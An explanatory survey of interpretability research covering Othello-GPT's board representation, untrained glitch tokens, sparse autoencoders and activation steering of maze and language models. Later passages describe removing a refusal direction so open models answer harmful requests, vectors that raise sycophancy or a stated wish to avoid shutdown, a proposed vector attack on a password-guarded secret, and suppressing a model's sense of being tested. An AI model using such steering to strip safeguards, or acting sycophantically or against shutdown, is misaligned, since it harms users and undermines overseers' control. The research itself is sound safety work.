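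Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. Short decision trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. The researchers also removed the neurons that respond to one way of making a square legal. The probability of moving there fell by an average of 0.057 when the square was legal in that way, and by 0.031 when it was legal in another way. The neurons clearly help the model predict legal moves, but it must have other ways of doing so.

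The model may predict some moves without using its internal representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so a rough rule may be enough to predict them. But editing the internal board still changed the model's predictions late in the game.

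### Does this count as a world model?

Whether Othello-GPT has a world model depends on the definition. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, define a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state of whatever produced the data, and Othello-GPT has one in that sense. They also trained models on both ordinary Othello and a variant with different rules. Directions found with one game could edit the model's internal board state in the other almost as well as directions found with that other game, so the two games share much of their representation.

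A stricter definition would require the model to use the board when it learns something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuning models on a small sample of labelled games. A model that uses the board should give the same label to two games that lead to the same position. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one that started from random weights scored 0.71. The trained model was also worse at telling different boards apart, and more likely to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves.

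These results are compatible with those from the probes and edits. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict legal moves. It learned to compute the board in order to do so, but nothing in its training taught it to start from the board when doing other tasks. The experiments establish that a model trained only to predict sequences can build and use a representation of the state underlying them. They are much weaker evidence about how widely the model can apply that representation.

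A model may still break the rules even when the board can be read from its internal vectors. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes opponents designed to expose errors in chess-playing transformers. For most of the models, at least one opponent exposed errors almost every time.

### Tokens that the models could not repeat

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, working at SERI MATS, made another discovery from a model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. They published it on 5 February 2023 in "SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)".

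They had been looking for prompts that would make a model produce a chosen output. As part of this, they sorted the embeddings of GPT-J, an open model, into clusters and noticed some odd tokens near the centres. Many of these tokens were also unusually close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. The odd tokens included " SolidGoldMagikarp", " petertodd" and " TheNitromeFan", each beginning with a space.

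Rumbelow and Watkins asked OpenAI's models to repeat these strings, and the models often couldn't. ChatGPT treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". Other replies were evasive or insulting. Some prompts produced different answers on different attempts even at temperature zero, where the model should always choose the most likely token.

The probable explanation is that developers choose a model's tokens from common strings in one collection of text, then train the model on another. Several of the odd tokens were the usernames of Reddit users who counted upwards together, one number per post. Their names were common enough to become tokens, but the models seem to have hardly seen them in training, so the tokens' embeddings had barely moved from their random starting values. By 14 February, ChatGPT no longer had trouble with these tokens.

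The explanation has held up. In 2024 Sander Land and Max Bartolo of Cohere built automatic tests for undertrained tokens and found such tokens in many language models. This is a modest but practical success for reading vectors, since researchers used the embedding table to find failures that few people would have thought to test for.

### Finding features without labels

A probe can detect only the features a researcher has thought to look for. Li's team looked for black and white, so they missed the linear representation. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find features without a researcher having to name them first.

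A sparse autoencoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths f, none of them negative, and then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions. Training minimises

(squared error of the rebuilt x) + α × (sum of the strengths).

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second pushes most strengths to zero, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct each activation from a few directions. The second term also biases the remaining strengths downward. If x is exactly one learned direction at strength 1, and α is 0.1, the loss at strength s is (1 − s)² + 0.1s, which is lowest at s = 0.95 rather than 1.

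Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture had tried the method in December 2022. They made artificial activations with 256 dimensions by combining a few features at a time from a set of 512. They knew the true directions, so they could match each one with the most similar direction the autoencoder had learned. With a suitable penalty, the matches were nearly perfect.

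Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs replicated this toy-model test on 2 June 2023 and released their code, since Conjecture's was private. Two weeks later they reported a replication in small transformers. Nobody knows the true features of a real transformer, so they trained autoencoders of different sizes and checked which directions appeared in more than one. They found many more of these shared directions than the model had dimensions, as superposition predicts. The text that activated them most strongly usually made sense to a human reader, but they hadn't yet compared this systematically with ordinary neurons. They made that comparison in a September paper with Aidan Ewart, Robert Huben and Sharkey, and it favoured the autoencoders. The paper lists MATS as one of Cunningham's affiliations.

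Sparse autoencoders had worked on artificial data built to suit them. Othello-GPT provided a harder test because its features were already known. In 2024 the same five researchers reported on the forum that a sparse autoencoder had found only 9 of the 180 board features that linear probes could find.

Results on language models have been disappointing too. In February 2025 Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues, including Nanda, compared classifiers built on sparse autoencoders with simpler ones on 113 datasets. The autoencoders gave no consistent advantage, even with scarce data, wrong labels and other complications. The following month Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that linear probes were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, especially requests unlike those in the training data, and that it was making sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

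Sparse autoencoders may still be useful where there are no labels to train a probe on. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, tried to detect illegal moves in Othello games by measuring how far Othello-GPT's activations jumped from one move to the next. Given one illegal and one legal move, the method scored the illegal one higher 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Using the best of eight kinds of sparse autoencoder raised this to 75 per cent.

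## Can a model be steered by adding a vector to its activations?

In early 2023 Alex Turner's MATS team changed where a maze-solving network went by adding vectors to its activations, without retraining it. By May they were using the same method to change what GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote about. They computed each vector by running a network on two inputs and subtracting one set of activations from the other, whereas Nanda had to train a probe to find the directions he edited in Othello-GPT.

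### Cheese and corners

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that moves a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer were MATS scholars mentored by Turner. Other researchers had trained the network on mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five area. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged, it reached the cheese 71 per cent of the time.

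To make the network ignore the cheese, the team took these steps:

1. They put the mouse at the start of a maze with cheese, ran the network, and stored its 32,768 activations at a layer about halfway through.
2. They removed the cheese and did the same again.
3. They subtracted the second set of activations from the first. The result was the "cheese vector".
4. They put the cheese back and let the mouse move, subtracting the cheese vector at that layer on every move.

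Turner illustrates this with a network that has two activations. If they are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without it, the cheese vector is (1, 1). If the activations at a later square are (4, 2), subtracting the vector gives (3, 1), and the network continues from there. At the starting square, the subtraction restores the activations for a maze without cheese. The result is more interesting elsewhere in the maze, where the same difference might not apply.

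The team tried this in 100 mazes. At the fork, the median probability of turning towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03.

Adding the vector, however, didn't make the network seek cheese more. A vector from one maze also usually failed in another unless the cheese was in about the same place. Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese at one location, rather than reducing a general tendency to seek it. This would explain both results, since a second signal would have little effect on a network that already detects the cheese. The explanation is incomplete, because in some mazes subtracting the vector changed the network's behavior differently than removing the cheese did.

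Turner then looked for a vector that would attract the mouse to the top-right corner. He opened a corridor to that corner of a maze and subtracted the original maze's activations from those for the edited maze. This was the first idea he tried, and he had given it a 30 per cent chance of working. Adding the vector drew the mouse towards the corner, including in some other mazes, but subtracting it did nothing, and Turner didn't know why. When he multiplied the vector by a large enough number, the network's choices stopped making sense. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

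The team also used the cheese vector to help find 11 channels that track the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds to the maze. Setting a single activation in one channel to 5.5 often made the mouse go to the matching part of the maze.

To check what these channels do, the team replaced their activations with those from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly convey where the cheese is. They can't be the network's only way of tracking it, because moving the cheese controlled the mouse better than any edit did.

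### From mazes to GPT-2-XL

Turner wrote the GPT-2-XL post with Monte MacDiarmid, David Udell, Mini and Lisa Thiergart. Turner and Cloud list Thiergart as another mentee from the winter cohort. Other researchers had already steered language models with vectors, but they used an optimisation procedure to find each one, while activation addition takes its vectors from ordinary prompts.

The post explains the method with a "wedding" vector. GPT-2-XL's residual stream has 1,600 numbers at each position, but the example is simplified to one. The researcher first runs the model on the prompt " wedding", which takes up two positions because the model's software puts a marker at the start of every text. Just before layer 6, the stream holds −10 at the marker and 36 at "wedding", and these two numbers are the steering vector.

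Next, the researcher runs the model on "I love dogs" and pauses before layer 6, where the stream holds 20 at "I", 35 at "love" and 5 at "dogs". The researcher adds −10 at the marker and 36 at "I", which raises "I" to 56, then resumes the run. The values at "love" and "dogs" haven't changed yet, but attention heads in the remaining layers can carry information from "I" to "dogs", where the model predicts the next word. With a coefficient of 2, the researcher would add −20 and 72 instead.

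The team usually subtracted a second prompt with the opposite meaning. If h is the residual stream for the text the model is completing, the steered stream is

h′ = h + c × (h("Love") − h("Hate"))

For this pair they set the coefficient c to 5 and added the result before layer 6. "Hate" is two tokens and "Love" is one, so they padded "Love" with a space to make the positions match.

Subtraction should help because much of the activation for a short prompt has little to do with the prompt's meaning. Suppose the stream holds 34 for "Love" and 26 for "Hate", with 30 common to both. Five times "Love" is 170, of which 150 is the common part, while five times the difference is 40, all from the contrast. The marker's value is the same for every prompt, so subtraction removes it completely.

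The team reported that pairing preserved the model's abilities better than not pairing, and that even subtracting the activations for a space helped. But a commenter who compared completions blind found the unpaired version more loving 15 times and the paired version 12 times, with no difference in coherence. Turner replied that the team's evidence probably came from early tests of other prompts, and that he had no experiment to cite.

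### What the team tested

Without steering, GPT-2-XL completed "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the love vector, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The team chose this pair from 30 attempts to get a striking example without swearing, and chose most of the other examples from three attempts each. Other vectors made the model write that Barack Obama was born in a secret CIA prison, or that people go to the Vatican to see the Eiffel Tower.

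The post also lists failures:

- "Love" without "Hate", at a coefficient of 10, produced rather unloving text.
- "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but the same words in lower case had little effect, although that vector was about as large.
- One vector still gave coherent text at a coefficient of 2,000, while another ruined it at 100.
- A vector meant to make the model follow the word "goose" with a special phrase produced nonsense.
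- An hour's search didn't turn up a vector that made the model speak French.

A commenter soon had more success with French. They took the activations for English sentences that switched to French partway through, subtracted the activations for the fully English versions, and summed 56 of these differences. With this sum added to its activations, GPT-2 Small began to produce something like French, though not good French. Turner got GPT-2-XL to switch too, but he suspected that such a large addition was mostly overwriting what the model had computed from the prompt.

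Examples chosen from several attempts can't show how often a method works, or whether any large disturbance would have the same effect. So the team added random vectors of the same size as "Anger" minus "Calm". At a coefficient of 1, a random vector made no visible difference. At 10, it changed the content somewhat, but the text stayed about as coherent as before. Across dozens of prompts, the anger vector usually changed the model's next-token probabilities less than a random vector did, even though it made the text angrier. The vector's direction evidently matters, which supports the linear representation hypothesis with causal evidence that a linear probe alone can't provide.

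The most careful test used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. A model that gives every token a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. The team asked GPT-4 for long summaries of trends in the wedding and shipping industries, split them into sentences, and measured GPT-2-XL's perplexity on each sentence with and without steering. They steered with " weddings" minus a space, at a coefficient of 1 before layer 16. For comparison, they also put the word "weddings" in front of each sentence without steering. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the unmodified model's:

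| Method | Wedding sentences | Unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| The word "weddings" in front | 0.890 | 1.132 |

If the unmodified model had a perplexity of 40 on both kinds of sentence, steering would reduce it to 35 on sentences about weddings and leave it at almost 40 on the others. The extra word would raise it to about 45 on unrelated sentences. Steering therefore improved the model's predictions of text about weddings without worsening its predictions of text about shipping, and it wasn't equivalent to inserting a word. However, the team pointed out that the extra word made a poor prompt, which nobody who wanted text about weddings would write.

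The result also depended on the layer and the coefficient. Adding the vector before layer 9 made the model noticeably worse at predicting text about shipping. At layer 16, coefficients above 3 began to damage its predictions, and the team acknowledged that the larger coefficients in some of their demonstrations had probably done the same.

### Goals and topics

Turner hoped to control much more than topics. In March he had conjectured that researchers could change properties of a model that matter for alignment by, for example, computing a "niceness vector" from two prompts and adding it to the model's activations. He put the chance of something like this working quickly in language models at 65 per cent. The May post suggested that activation additions might change which goals a network pursues while it runs, but said they might only make "cute but relatively unimportant stylistic modifications".

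None of the GPT-2-XL experiments tested whether a goal had changed. The maze experiments are better evidence of a changed goal because the mouse goes somewhere else. But the cheese vector seems mainly to hide the cheese from the network, and the top-right vector may work by making the network respond as if there were an open route to the corner. Both vectors could therefore redirect the mouse by changing what the network perceives, without changing its goal.

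Tristan Hume proposed a better test. Researchers would tell a model to keep a secret unless someone gave a password, check that it obeyed, and then try to make it reveal the secret by adding an "I can't keep secrets" vector. Turner thought a competent team had a 65 per cent chance of managing this within eight months.

One reader called the post the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment they had seen. They later decided that training models on human feedback was more impressive, but kept the post in their all-time top ten. The reader also objected to Turner's earlier name for the method, "algebraic value editing", because nobody knows what a model's values are. Turner had already dropped the name for that reason. Another commenter wanted a proper comparison with earlier work that adds vectors to a model's weights. Turner answered that, unlike his vectors, those require fine-tuning.

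### The paper and Llama 2

In *ActAdd steering language models without optimization*, the team announced a paper with "a few systematic tests". *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) repeated the perplexity experiment on sentences from 300,000 web documents, with similar results. At the best layer, more than 90 per cent of GPT-2-XL's steered completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2 per cent without steering.

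A 2024 revision of the paper tested whether steering could make text less toxic. On 1,000 prompts, steering reduced the average toxicity score of Meta's OPT model from 0.134 to 0.112. For the newer Llama 3, the score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108. Prompting raised OPT's score to 0.200, but OPT is a weak test of prompting because its developers hadn't trained it to follow instructions.

Steering worked better on sentiment. When Turner and colleagues asked Llama 3 to continue negative film reviews, the share of positive continuations rose from 42 to 67 per cent. The text also became much less fluent, with its perplexity, as measured by another model, rising from 6.1 to 15.2. The paper reports almost no effect on factual knowledge, but that test used the wedding vector, so it doesn't show how the sentiment vectors affect factual knowledge. The researchers didn't test reasoning.

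The May post had noted that nobody on the team had yet tried averaging vectors over many prompts. Nina Rimsky, a scholar in the summer 2023 MATS cohort, did this with Turner and others in a method called contrastive activation addition. They used hundreds of multiple-choice questions about a behaviour such as sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear. For sycophancy and most other behaviours they took the questions from Anthropic's existing test sets, and they had GPT-4 generate the rest. Each question appeared twice, once followed by the letter of the sycophantic answer and once by the letter of the other answer. They subtracted the activations at the second letter from those at the first, and averaged the differences over all the questions:

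v = average of [h(question + sycophantic answer) − h(question + other answer)]

The two halves of each pair differ only in the answer, and averaging removes much of what is specific to any one question. The researchers then added a multiple of v at every position after the user's message. This made the chat versions of Llama 2 either more sycophantic or less, depending on the multiple's sign. The method also worked for several other behaviours, including refusal and stating a wish to avoid being shut down. It added to the effects of system prompts and fine-tuning, and scores on a test of general knowledge fell only slightly. This is much closer to what Turner had hoped for, although most of the tests measured how models answered questions about behaviour, not how they act when something is at stake.

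### Reliability and rivals

Steering can raise a behaviour's average score while lowering it on many inputs. If it raises the score by 3 points on 60 inputs and lowers it by 1 point on the other 40, the average still rises by 1.4 points. Daniel Tan and colleagues found this pattern in 2024 when they tested contrastive vectors on dozens of behaviours. For some behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on nearly half the inputs. Part of the apparent success also came from irrelevant biases, such as a vector that favoured one answer letter. Work in 2025 found that vectors tend to be more reliable when the differences being averaged point in similar directions, which researchers can check before using a vector.

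Refusal is one of the best examples of steering. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues, including Nanda, found a single direction for it in each of 13 open chat models. Removing the direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Steering can therefore change a behaviour that developers care about, but this also means that anyone with access to a model's weights can easily remove one of its main safeguards. In 2025 other researchers reported that even random vectors could make safety-trained models comply with some harmful requests, so the coherent text in Turner's random-vector test did not rule out important changes in the model's behaviour.

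Casper's standard also requires steering to beat the alternatives, which it mostly hasn't done on ordinary tasks. In early 2025, Stanford researchers compared ways of making Google's Gemma 2 models write about hundreds of concepts. Prompting worked best and fine-tuning came second, ahead of vectors made by subtracting average activations.

Turner had a similar experience at Google DeepMind, where he and his colleagues trained steering vectors that raised early Gemini 1.5 models' scores on a truthfulness test by more than 10 per cent. Prompting was much more effective on an updated version of Gemini 1.5. Their vectors no longer beat it, and they ended the project.

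In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude in which researchers had fixed one sparse-autoencoder feature at a high value, which made the model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in almost every conversation. That October, the company reported that moderate steering with features related to social bias could shift the model's answers without much loss of ability. But a feature related to one kind of bias sometimes affected another, so a feature's name didn't reliably indicate everything it would change.

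In 2025 researchers working with Anthropic computed vectors for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Subtracting a vector from a finished model reduced the trait but also made the model less capable. They got better results by adding the vector while fine-tuning the model on data that would otherwise teach it the trait, then removing the vector afterwards. They attributed this to the vector already supplying the trait during training, so that fine-tuning changed the weights less in that direction.

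Steering has a clearer advantage when a prompt would spoil the experiment. For example, in tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. Telling a model that it isn't being tested could easily make it more suspicious, whereas changing its activations adds nothing to the text it reads.
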